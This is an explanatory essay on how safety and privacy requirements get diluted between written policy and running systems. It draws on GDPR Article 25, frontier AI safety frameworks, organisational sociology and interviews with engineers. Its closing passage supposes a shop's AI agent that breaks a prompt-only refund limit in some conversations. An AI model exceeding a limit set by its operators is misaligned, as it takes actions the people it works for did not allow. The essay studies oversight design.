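# How safety requirements get watered down between written policy and deployed system

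## What does it mean for a safety requirement to be watered down?

A safety requirement is a written statement of what someone must do to protect other people, whether in a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy. The protection comes from a safeguard in the working system, such as a default setting, a filter or a power to stop the system. Lawyers, managers, engineers and operators all help turn the requirement into a safeguard, and protection can be lost in the process. A requirement is watered down when protection is lost and neither lower risk nor an equal substitute justifies the loss.

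Political scientists described the gap long before anyone wrote safety rules for software. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, distinguished "policy", the goal officials state, from "performance", the service that reaches people. They complained that many of their colleagues assumed a policy would be carried out once a government had made it.

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), is the European Union's main law on personal data. It places most of its duties on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process people's data. Article 25 requires them to build data protection into a system from the start, a principle usually called privacy by design.

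A model card is a short standard document in which a developer states an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. AI companies publish a longer safety document, the system card, with a major release. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how developers put responsible AI principles into practice. They warn that a card written by hand after development can quickly fall behind the code and data it describes.

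A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Its main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these thresholds as "if-then commitments". Companies promised to set them at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require them.

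### From text to running system

A requirement usually passes through five steps, and different people decide at each.

| Step | Who usually decides | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Law or public commitment | Legislators; for a voluntary promise, company leaders | The protection people should get |
| Internal policy | Lawyers, compliance and policy staff | What the text means for this organisation |
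| Technical specification | Product managers, with domain experts and safety reviewers | What the system must do, in terms a team can build and test |
| Code and configuration | Engineers, outside suppliers, AI coding agents | How the system behaves and which settings it starts with |
| Daily operation | Operators and support staff | How to handle alerts, exceptions and updates |

At every step, somebody has to fill in what the earlier text left open. Quade (1980), in *Implementation*, gives the example of a city that has decided to build a subway. The study behind the decision did not need to specify the street corner for the station near city hall, but the builders must choose one, and the merchants on the other corner will protest. Nirujan and colleagues describe a similar problem in software, the "Policy-to-Code Gap": developers cannot tell from a principle such as fairness or human oversight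 what to build, what to measure or when to intervene, and two teams can read the same principle differently.

Software can meet a precise specification and still not do what people intended. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes two reasons software can pass its tests and then fail in use: a requirement gap between what people intend and what the specification states, and a model gap between the test conditions and the real world. In the paper's example, the specification for a small database never states that the program must store the values that clients send, and the test generates predictable values, so a program that does not store them can still pass. The developer of such a program, human or machine, has met the requirement as written.

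The people near the bottom of the table also have more power than an organisation chart shows. Van Meter and Van Horn drew on studies of hospital attendants, factory maintenance workers and prison inmates, who influenced what their institutions did despite their low rank. Much the same can be true of an engineer who is the only person who knows what a setting does, or an operator who receives the alarms. Nirujan and colleagues report that repeated alarms with no clear action to take can lead teams to ignore their monitoring tools or turn them off.

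With frontier safety frameworks, company leaders write both the public commitment and the internal policy, often in a single document, and they can also rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 of September 2023 to version 3.4. These frameworks are designed to be revised, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among their shared features. Protection can therefore be lost when the text itself changes, as well as between the text and the deployed system. A similar but slower process occurs in public law, where regulated organisations come to define what the law regulating them means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman calls this legal endogeneity.

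### Where a requirement can shrink

It is easier to judge how much of a requirement survives once it is divided into parts. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023), a review of 270 computer-science papers on privacy law, sorts the features of 25 privacy laws under headings that include definitions, obligations, applicability and enforcement. Five parts are enough here: whom the requirement binds, what it covers, how strongly it protects, when it applies and who checks compliance. Any one of these can change while the others stay intact, which is one reason dilution is hard to see.

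A requirement often binds fewer parties than readers expect. Article 25 of the GDPR binds data controllers, but the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) acknowledge that it does not directly address the firms that produce the software controllers use. The law only encourages those firms to take data protection into account. A business that buys a finished product is therefore responsible for a design it may be unable to change. Within a company, a requirement similarly binds fewer people when the policy covers staff but not contractors.

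What a rule covers depends on how its terms are defined. The GDPR's rules on storing and processing personal data do not apply to anonymous data, so a company that classes a data set as anonymous takes it outside those rules, even though the classification may be wrong. Birrell and colleagues cite work by Cohen showing that common anonymisation techniques might fall short of the law's standard.

How well a rule protects people often depends on a few loosely defined words. Article 25(1) requires a controller to choose "appropriate" measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. The Board says a controller may choose a cheaper measure if it works equally well, but cost does not justify leaving data protection out of the design. An organisation in a hurry can misread the mention of cost as permission to do less.

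A rule can take effect later or apply for less time without any change to its wording. Article 25 of the GDPR applies both when the controller decides how to process data and throughout the processing. A company that holds only one review, before launch, has dropped the second part. In a frontier safety framework, a stronger safeguard applies once a model reaches a capability threshold. Raising the threshold or running the test late delays that safeguard, even if its description stays the same.

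The Board lets controllers choose their own indicators of effectiveness, such as a reduction in complaints. This flexibility is sensible because a hospital and a games company need different measures. But complaints also fall when people cannot find the complaint form, and a controller that chooses its own indicator has little reason to investigate why complaints fell.

### Telling dilution from other kinds of failure

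Most cases can be sorted by asking whether protection fell, whether the risk fell too, whether the organisation put an equal substitute in place, and whether it disclosed the change. A requirement has been watered down if protection fell and neither a matching drop in risk nor an equal substitute makes up for the loss.

A company that announces a weaker safeguard has still weakened it. But outsiders need that disclosure to ask the other three questions, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own risks. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on a third-party review which found that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. Some of those changes might have good reasons behind them, but users and regulators cannot weigh the reasons for a change they have not noticed.

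In an open violation, the organisation plainly fails to do what the text requires. For example, the GDPR gives people a right to see the data a company holds on them, normally within 30 days. Birrell and colleagues describe an experiment by Kröger and others in which 19 to 28 percent of mobile apps violated this requirement by failing to handle a request in that time. In 2019, 6 percent of companies in the same line of research replied with the types of data they held but left out the data itself. This looks much more like dilution, because somebody can log the request as complete even though the person who asked has learned little. A lawyer may well call it a breach too. The two categories overlap at the edge, especially under a law like Article 25, which requires measures to work "in an effective manner" and so makes some kinds of dilution unlawful in themselves.

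Justified adaptation also departs from the original plan, sometimes a long way. The Board's guidelines allow a controller to replace an expensive measure with a cheaper one that is equally effective. Refusing to adapt can even reduce protection because, as the Board points out, a measure that was once adequate may become inadequate as technology advances.

Some rules are already weak when written. Van Meter and Van Horn observed that officials may implement a policy effectively and still achieve little because it was ill-conceived. Quade adds that circumstances may have changed since the decision, and warns against automatically blaming the organisation that carried it out. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that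 adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Implementing such weak commitments faithfully achieves little, so the remedy is to improve the text. Vagueness also makes it hard to test whether protection fell, because the test needs a starting level to measure from.

### One duty followed down the path

Article 25(2) of the GDPR is a useful example because it is short and concrete. By default, meaning before the user changes any settings, a controller may process "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". The duty covers how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. The controller must also keep the data from reaching an indefinite number of people without some action by the person concerned.

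A running app, for example, might exist to show runners their distance and pace. The law leaves it to the company to state that purpose, and its lawyers write an internal policy that lets the app collect what it needs "to provide and improve the service". The harmless-looking word "improve" adds a second purpose, so data that were merely useful now count as necessary.

The product manager turns the policy into a specification. The app will upload the runner's full route, although the phone could calculate distance and pace itself, and the company will keep routes for two years to recommend new ones later. An engineer then adds a ready-made analytics tool and keeps its default settings, so it also sends the phone's identifier to the supplier. She writes the two-year deletion routine for the main database but forgets the backups. Some months after launch, an update switches an optional location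 feature back on for people who had turned it off. The support team treats the complaints as a technical fault and closes them one by one.

Each of these people could claim, more or less honestly, to have followed the document they worked from. Yet compared with what Article 25(2) requires, the running app collects more data, uses it for more purposes, stores it longer and gives wider access to it. The risk to runners has not fallen, since a route can reveal a home address, and nobody has replaced the lost protections. The requirement has therefore been diluted, with an error or two mixed in. If the company had also made every route public by default, it would have openly violated the article, which expressly forbids that.

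The same process can also preserve the duty. Suppose the engineer calculates distance on the phone and uploads only the totals, and the company then decides to keep those totals for three years instead of two. The longer storage weakens protection in one respect, but uploading only totals reduces the risk by much more, because they don't reveal where anyone lives. If the company can show that runners need three years of totals to follow their progress, and tells them so, the longer period is a fair adaptation.

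### The arithmetic of small losses

None of the people in the running app weakened the requirement by much. But suppose each of the five steps keeps 90 percent of the protection that reaches it. Then about 59 percent of the original protection remains (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If each step keeps 95 percent, about 77 percent remains, and if each keeps 80 percent, about 33 percent remains.

These numbers are illustrative and assume that the steps are independent, which real steps often are not. If all five teams neglect the same tenth of users, say those with old phones, the requirement still covers 90 percent of users, but if each team neglects a different tenth, it covers only half. A careful engineer can also restore something the policy left out, and a single bad default can undo everything the other four steps preserved.

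Pressman and Wildavsky used similar reasoning in a well-known 1970s study of a federal development programme in Oakland. They multiplied the chances of approval at each point where somebody had to agree, and the product was so low that the success of any federal programme looked like a paradox. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined the model and found that its result depended on its assumptions and computations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of implementation. The 59 percent calls for the same caution because it is not an estimate of what happens in any real company, but it does show why an auditor who examines one step and finds nine tenths of the protection still there has learned rather little about what reaches the user.

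## Why do organisations that intend to comply deliver less than the rule asks?

An organisation can weaken a rule's protection at each of these steps even when its lawyers, managers and engineers all want to comply. Sociologists have studied the problem since the 1970s, first in schools and hospitals and later in the personnel departments of American companies. Their work suggests that daily practice can differ from formal policy for a long time, and that courts may come to accept the policy as proof that the practice complies.

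### Policy on paper and work in practice

Researchers had long found that staff in many organisations broke rules, ignored decisions and subverted inspections. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations still kept adding offices, programmes and written procedures. The standard answer was that complicated work needs coordination. Meyer and Rowan added that the public, the professions and the law expect a proper organisation to have these things. A company with a safety programme looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence. Looking responsible brings money and support, so the company has good reason to keep the programme whether or not it makes anyone safer.

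However, the programme may fit the work badly. Because rules are general, a compulsory curriculum may be wrong for a particular group of pupils. Rules from different sources can also contradict each other. An organisation that openly rejects the rules loses the support they bring. If it admits that they do not fit, or promises to reform later, it concedes that its present structure is defective. Meyer and Rowan describe a more comfortable solution, which they call decoupling, where the organisation keeps the formal structure but lets its staff do the work in whatever way is practical.

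Managers in a decoupled organisation delegate to professionals and do not check the results closely. They describe goals as activities, so a hospital commits to treating patients rather than curing them. They collect little data on performance and turn inspection into a ceremony, because a serious inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or acting in bad faith. None of this requires anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", because employees who believe in the organisation work hard behind the scenes to keep it running. A privacy officer can write a careful policy that an equally careful engineer in the same organisation never reads.

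Decoupling should be most common where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. Meyer and Rowan point out that a buyer or a government can inspect a car and condemn it, but legal action cannot so easily discredit a high-school graduate. Safeguards are often hard to judge too. Users of the running app described earlier would notice at once if it crashed, but they cannot see whether the company has deleted their routes from its backups, so the company will probably be stricter about preventing crashes than about deleting data. Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical and gives examples but no measurements of its own, so it explains how the gap can arise but not how common it is.

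### How employers helped to define discrimination law

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations mostly take their structures from the world around them. Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity adds that organisations also influence the law. She studied Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids US employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

*Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) examined how formal grievance procedures spread for employees without a union. The civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and employers responded by giving staff an official way to complain. Large employers, those close to the public sphere and those with separate personnel departments were the most exposed to this pressure. Title VII did not require such procedures. *The endogeneity of legal regulation*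 (1999) used the procedures as a case study of legal endogeneity.

Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes the process in six stages, which Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) summarises and then applies to privacy. The process starts with a law that is vague or that rewards procedure. Title VII, for example, forbids discrimination but does not define it or give courts a method for recognising it. Employers therefore needed someone to explain what the law required, and this task fell to personnel managers and company lawyers. In the second stage, professional framing, they tended to present the law as a risk of lawsuits. This leads employers to seek protection from lawsuits, which they can get in other ways besides hiring fairly.

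The professionals then built symbolic structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, diversity offices, training courses and internal hearings. These look legitimate because they resemble things already respected in law. They can also do good. A policy can shape a company's culture, and a fair hearing gives a victim the chance to speak. A structure becomes merely symbolic when the employer never enforces the policy, gives the diversity officer no power or lets the review board reject every claim.

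In the fourth stage, which Edelman calls managerialization, people use the structures to decide, case by case, what the law means. An employee who believes she was denied a promotion because of her sex goes to the diversity officer, who works for the same company. The officer may ask for proof and pass the claim to an internal review team, and company lawyers also take part. The process resembles a court's but offers few of a court's protections. The vocabulary also changes. Edelman and two colleagues found that managers spoke of "diversity" and stretched the word to cover dress and communication style, which made race and sex seem like just two differences among many.

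In the fifth stage, mobilization, an employee tries to use her rights. Management lawyers discourage employees from making internal complaints, yet cite the complaint procedure against those who go to court. Krieger, Best and Edelman add in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that employees and even their own lawyers may take a formal procedure as a sign that the employer has complied, or that a lawsuit would cost too much. If the case goes ahead, the two sides may spend much of their time arguing about the procedure instead of what happened to the employee.

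### How a grievance procedure became a defence

In the sixth stage, courts defer to employers' structures. Judges first mention the structures, then treat them as relevant evidence, and finally accept their existence as enough to show that the employer did not discriminate. Two US Supreme Court decisions on sexual harassment encouraged employers to rely on these structures.

In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the bank argued that its grievance procedure and its policy against discrimination should protect it from liability. The Court held that merely having a procedure was not enough, but added that the argument would have been stronger if the procedure had been better designed to encourage victims to come forward. Employers' lawyers could read this as advice on what kind of procedure to set up.

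*Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) turned the suggestion into a formal defence. The employer has to prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. The city lost because it had never circulated its policy to the lifeguards on its beaches. Formally, the Court required a procedure that works, but an employer can easily show a judge a written policy and a signed training form, while it is much harder to show whether staff trust the complaints office. The second half of the defence also allows the employer to benefit when employees don't use the procedure, although they may have avoided it because they had seen it fail.

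Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned the employer's structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them by inferring that there had been no discrimination without examining whether the structures worked. Deference rose over the period. *Faragher* came only at the end, so the rise cannot simply reflect judges following it. Judges also deferred more often in cases about an employer's intent than in harassment cases, where the Supreme Court had expressly made such procedures relevant. This fits the theory well, because a judge cannot observe intent and may rely instead on outward signs of a well-run company.

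Krieger and colleagues also looked at who won in the same set of opinions. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on their structures without scrutiny, and the effect was stronger among liberal judges, who were otherwise more favourable to employees. This does not prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who already thinks a claim is weak may cite the company's policy as one more reason to reject it, and an employer with a good procedure may discriminate less. However, Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that many of the most common structures, including diversity training and networking programmes, do little for women and minorities. The same research found that agreements increased the number of women and minority managers when they set hiring or promotion targets and somebody would hold the employer to account for meeting them.

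### From risk to the individual to risk to the company

Waldman studied whether the same thing was happening in privacy law. He attended industry conferences between 2017 and 2019 and interviewed privacy professionals from technology, aerospace, retail, finance and travel companies. He surveyed staff at technology companies and their suppliers, sat in on webinars, and read trade journals and law-firm blogs. He also drew on an earlier twenty-month series of interviews that included engineers.

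His main finding concerns the word "risk". The GDPR requires companies to match their safeguards to the risk that data processing poses to the people concerned. All the lawyers and privacy professionals Waldman asked understood this. Yet one deputy general counsel said that many programmes he had seen dealt with the company's own risks, such as fines, lawsuits, bad publicity or having to testify before Congress. A partner at an international law firm agreed that risk programmes often turn into this. Similarly, an article in a data-protection journal acknowledged the GDPR's focus on individuals but spent most of its length on how companies could use privacy assessments to reduce their exposure to penalties.

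Suppose a safeguard would cost a company €200,000 and spare its users €1 million of harm. Without it, the company faces a 2 percent chance of a €5 million penalty, an expected cost of €100,000. The safeguard would remove that risk but costs twice as much as it saves the company. A set of documents costing €20,000 might halve the expected penalty, saving €50,000. A company that counts only its own risk will pay for the documents, and its users will still suffer the full €1 million of harm.

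Stronger enforcement can make the safeguard the better financial choice. If the chance of a penalty rises to 10 percent, the expected cost of the penalty becomes €500,000. The safeguard then leaves the company €300,000 better off after its cost, compared with €230,000 for the documents. Risk to the company can therefore stand in for risk to the individual when regulators are active and penalise actual harm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy regulator in the United States, averaged only about ten privacy cases a year by its own count.

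### The assessment as a paper trail

The GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company should identify the threats to those people, consider alternatives and choose measures to reduce the danger. Sometimes it should drop the plan. But if the company thinks mainly about its own legal exposure, it will treat finishing the document as the goal, because the document will be useful evidence in a dispute.

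A risk and compliance executive in New York told Waldman that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals he interviewed agreed with that description. A company with such a log can answer a complaint about a harmful product by pointing out that it assessed the product first. Waldman argues that this puts users and regulators on the defensive and may discourage them from pursuing the matter. His later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, adds that people who repeatedly complete assessments come to believe that privacy law consists of filling in documents.

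These interviews show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Waldman met many of his subjects at professional conferences and found some earlier ones through referrals from other interviewees. People who attend such events may be more committed to privacy than their colleagues, or more willing to talk. Even in a random sample, eleven out of thirteen would be consistent with a true share of about 58 to 96 percent. A company that keeps a log to defend itself has not necessarily neglected the substance of the rule, since a conscientious company would keep one too.

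Waldman's evidence from official documents does not depend on who agreed to speak to him. Under a 2011 settlement with the FTC, Google had to have an independent outsider regularly assess its privacy programme. The first report, public only in redacted form, concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, in words that closely followed the FTC's order. It cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. An ordinary auditor would have examined the evidence independently. Waldman regards the FTC's acceptance of such reports as an early form of the deference Edelman found in the courts, though he acknowledges that the newer privacy laws are too recent for a firm judgement.

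### Designing for the test

Companies can learn to do well on whatever measurement a regulator uses to judge results. This weakens performance-based rules, the obvious remedy for paperwork, which state the result a company must achieve and leave the method open. Waldman cites *The Law of the Test* (2017), a study of US diesel emissions rules by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash. They criticise performance-based rules partly because such rules encourage companies to design for the test rather than to improve safety as a whole.

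In diesel emissions tests, for example, a laboratory runs the vehicle through a fixed sequence of speeds, which the manufacturer knows in advance, and measures the exhaust. Some engineers concentrate on the conditions the test covers and pay little attention to the rest. They may break no rule, but the vehicle pollutes more on the road than the people who wrote the rule intended. Volkswagen plainly broke the rules by installing software that recognised the test and switched the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted, as US regulators announced in 2015.

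This kind of loss occurs because the test measures only part of what the rule is meant to protect. Decoupling does not explain it, since the engineers follow the rule closely and the company may check their work often. More frequent inspections with the same test will not help, but measuring exhaust on ordinary roads might.

### The case for open-ended rules and assessments

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field and found that many treated the law as a minimum. Some described themselves as stewards of other people's data and saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers, employees and society. Bamberger and Mulligan gave part of the credit to open-ended law combined with active regulators. The FTC can act against "unfair" practices, but there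 is no complete list of them. A privacy officer therefore has to think about what customers and the regulator might object to next, and can use that uncertainty to persuade her own executives.

This seriously challenges the idea that vague law leads to empty compliance. Its main weakness is that the interviewees were leaders in the field, who are likely to work for better companies than average, and they were describing their own work. Waldman, who draws on the same research, does not dispute that such people exist, but suggests that their ideas may fail to reach the engineers who build the product. If so, both studies could be accurate about different levels of the same organisation.

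Several privacy managers told Waldman in interviews that they wanted clearer rules. One chief privacy officer said a specific requirement would let her tell executives that they had to comply. But how closely somebody checks the result probably matters more than how precisely the rule is worded. Organisations can respond to a clear procedural rule with paperwork, and they can put real effort into following a vague one if a regulator is watching.

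Lawyers can also make a good case for impact assessments. A team that has to write down which data it wants, and why, may discover that it needs less while the design is still easy to change. Regulators can also use the written record for later checks. The GDPR requires companies to keep records of their processing, so documentation is part of compliance. Privacy lawyers still remember what the assessment is for. In a 2016 paper, a policy centre at the law firm Hunton & Williams stated clearly that the GDPR is concerned with risk to the individual.

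Waldman concedes that talking about risk to the company can also help. Some executives still see privacy as an obstacle to profit, and a possible fine of 4 percent of global revenue gets their attention. Talking about risk also gives the privacy officer a place in important decisions. A former chief privacy officer in Chicago told him about having to serve "two masters: the regulators and our bosses", and said that a chief executive could easily sideline a privacy office that pushed too hard. Waldman accepts that many compliance structures do restrain abuse, but he objects when companies and regulators treat those structures as sufficient.

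### What would tell the two accounts apart?

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to compare companies' paperwork with their products. More interviews are unlikely to settle it, because a sincere privacy officer would describe the job in much the same way whether or not the company's policies affected its products. Counting policies or completed assessments would not help either, since both accounts predict plenty of them.

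| What to observe | If compliance is mostly symbolic | If compliance has substance |
|---|---|---|
| Designs before and after an assessment | Almost the same | Some collect less data, and the company drops a few |
| Data that outsiders find a running product collecting | No less after a thorough assessment than after a quick one | Less after a thorough assessment |
| Objections from the privacy office | Rarely change or delay a launch | Sometimes change or delay a launch |
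| Behaviour outside the official test | Clearly worse than in the test | About the same as in the test |

For the first comparison, which is the most direct, researchers could take a random sample of assessments from several companies and compare the design before each assessment with what the company released. They would have to include abandoned projects, which leave no product to examine but may be the assessments' greatest successes. They would also need to allow for companies that care about privacy and would have collected less data even without an assessment. One way is to compare similar companies just above and just below a legal threshold at which assessments become mandatory.

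Research on employment discrimination has come closer to this kind of evidence, because anyone with access to staff records can count women and minority managers. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. The hiring and promotion targets that Krieger and colleagues describe suggest one condition, a concrete goal for which somebody will hold the organisation to account. Waldman recommends something similar for privacy, which is to judge the managers of each business unit by whether a new product collects as little data as it can, uses the data for a single purpose and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

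## What happens to a requirement when engineers turn it into a design?

Ann Cavoukian developed the idea of privacy by design in the 1990s and published its seven principles in 2009, while she was Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, quotes her description of it as "the philosophy and approach of embedding privacy into the design specifications" of technologies. Under her principles, developers should prevent privacy harms instead of repairing them, protect people by default and build privacy into the design. They should also keep the product fully functional, secure data for as long as they hold it, open their practices to outside checks and put users' interests first. These principles are too general for an engineer to determine from them which column to remove from a database.

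Article 25 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, made privacy by design a legal duty. It requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put data-protection principles into practice. It gives one example of a measure, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere), and one of a principle, data minimisation (collecting no more data than the purpose needs). Cavoukian had rejected the idea that privacy requires sacrificing other goals, but Article 25 lets controllers weigh "the state of the art, the cost of implementation" and the risk to people.

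Two developers of the running app described earlier could read these words and build different products. One might calculate distances on the phone, while the other uploads every route, encrypts it and calls that appropriate because most competitors do the same. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines link "state of the art" to technology available on the market, which rules out demanding a laboratory prototype but does not settle which available product is good enough. Cost is just as uncertain because it depends on how far ahead the company looks. Processing on the phone may take an extra month to build but save years of server bills.

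The open wording lets the duty keep pace with technology, but someone has to decide what it means for each product. Waldman lists privacy by design among the legal tools so unclear that professionals have wide latitude to define them, and engineers make many of the detailed decisions.

### How engineers understand privacy

*Designing Without Privacy* draws on interviews Waldman conducted with forty technologists and lawyers in 2016 and 2017. Many equated privacy with encryption or with notifying users of what a company does with their data. Few engineers remembered a one-to-one meeting with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work, although some had attended short general sessions on security. Many thought user privacy was outside their job. The chief privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan had interviewed, who did not write the code, described a much broader idea of privacy.

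The messaging app Snapchat had users choose how many seconds a photo or video would last before it disappeared. But recipients could save it in several ways, and until October 2013 the app stored videos in an unprotected part of the phone. The first version of the game Pokémon Go had full access to the Google accounts of players who signed in with Google, including their email. Its developers called this a mistake. Neither case shows what instructions the engineers had, so both are better evidence that a design can fall short than of why it does.

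All of Waldman's interviewees worked in the United States, before the GDPR applied, so his study cannot show how engineers respond to Article 25. He also warns that the sample does not represent the profession. But he found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at making privacy part of design.

Hadar and colleagues interviewed 27 software developers for *Privacy by Designers* (2018) and found that they discussed privacy using the vocabulary of data security. This led them to think mainly about threats from outside the organisation, and much less about what their own employer might do with the data. They also preferred to address privacy through policies rather than changes to the system's architecture. Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich interviewed six senior engineers for *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2019). These engineers often felt that privacy was not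 their responsibility or not under their control, and dealing with lawyers frustrated them. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the complaint about control is more striking because it came from senior engineers.

In *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), thirty professional developers wrote software that had to comply with the GDPR. Some received explicit reminders about privacy, and some could consult a privacy expert. Most of the implementations still did not comply, according to the research review in *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026). A laboratory task leaves out the colleagues and reviewers who might catch a mistake at work, but the result suggests that engineers fail to comply not only because they forget about privacy or have nobody to ask.

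### From limits on collection to encryption, notices and settings

These studies help explain why a requirement to collect less data often becomes a requirement to protect the data that is collected. Engineers have familiar tools for protecting data. They can add encryption from a standard library and test that it works. Removing data is harder because a product manager may want it for a future feature, and an engineer who feels little control over the product is unlikely to win that argument.

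| What the team builds | Whom it helps | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored data | Users, if an outsider steals the files | What the company collects and does with the data |
| A privacy notice | Users who read and understand it | The amount of data the product collects |
| An optional privacy setting | Users who find it and switch it on | What happens to everyone else |

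An optional setting conflicts with the duty in Article 25(2) of the GDPR to protect people by default. The other two measures are useful, and the GDPR requires versions of both. Some forms of encryption also restrict the company, for example when only the user holds the key. These measures weaken the requirement only if they replace a limit on collection.

Developers may not notice the substitution. *From Regulation to Engineering* cites a study in which developers worried less than users about data aggregation, which means combining many pieces of information about a person. They preferred technical measures such as anonymisation to measures based on privacy law or policies. In another study, developers were not concerned about collecting personal data from many users and believed they handled it correctly. A team with these views could review its own design in good faith and find no problem.

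### The AI Act in one development team

Outsiders rarely see how a team translates a law into tasks. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) could follow the process at an AI startup because Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer.

The startup makes AI software that supports training and work in industrial settings, and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products fell outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but its leaders wanted to prepare for that category's stricter rules. The company already held a certificate for its management of AI, but the certificate covers the organisation's processes, while the Act regulates individual systems, including what each must log and document.

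Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight staff members, seven of them developers, spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them. The company's leaders considered that the most time they could spare.

Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and the team wanted a record of each step its AI took to help trace errors that customers reported. The team installed one tool for both purposes. The product already met other requirements. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and a check showed that the product's feature names, icons and introductory messages already did this, so the team only had to document it.

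The developers saw little connection between the third group of requirements and the quality of their product. They rated the benefit of technical documentation beyond compliance as "negligible". They already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and thought a formal, auditable process would mainly serve auditors. On a chart of effort against impact, both requirements fell in the corner labelled "Money Pit". Data governance fell there too, because the team used other companies' models instead of training its own and struggled to tell what the rules required of it. The team was also unsure whether to write full documentation or wait for the simplified form that the Act promises small companies, which was still unavailable eighteen months after enactment.

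This third group tends to become paperwork because developers have little reason to maintain a document they never expect to use. They can write enough to satisfy an auditor and not update it when the system changes. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe this as a risk, but they followed the work for only eight weeks, too short to see whether the documents went out of date. They also defend documentation, because outsiders need evidence to check a company that has an interest in the result. They suggest showing developers how the same document could help them understand and improve their own system.

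The first two groups need checking as well. A log that is good enough for fixing errors may lack the records needed to spot a slowly growing risk, and a team that judges its own practice sufficient may be wrong. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that a workshop cannot guarantee that a team's plans match the law. The workshop changed some attitudes, and one participant stopped seeing governance as simply a "necessary evil". Yet seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

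### Safeguards that practitioners recommend but do not use

Engineers may also know which safeguard they want and still not build it. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. All had experience with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They worried that a model would invent facts or miss an attack because it had no information about their network.

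Participants in almost every interview suggested retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy, in which software first searches the organisation's own records and then gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Only one participant reported using it. Many also proposed training a model further on security data, but none had done so. They recommended running models on the organisation's own computers to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 participants reported using commercial cloud models at work.

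Participants explained the gap by saying that their security products did not work well together, which made it hard to supply a model with the right records, and that they lacked the data and expertise to train one. Many also felt pressure to adopt the technology before competitors did. The gap shows that knowing about a safeguard is not enough to get it into use. It is not evidence of broken commitments, because no written rule required these safeguards and some participants were describing an ideal system they had not yet built.

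One safeguard survived. A security chief explained that each customer's data sat on a separate server and that the new AI tools inherited this separation, so nobody had to remember a new rule. Another security chief reported that employees bypassed their organisation's safeguards by forwarding data to their private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

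Engineers face the same choice when they put limits on an AI system. Suppose a shop's AI agent may refund up to €100 without a manager's approval. The engineers can build the limit into the payment software, which then rejects any larger refund no matter what the model requests. Or they can write it into the prompt, the instructions the model receives. The prompt takes a minute to change, but it only makes a forbidden refund less likely. A model that obeys 99.9 percent of the time would still break the limit about ten times in 10,000 conversations where a customer asks for more.

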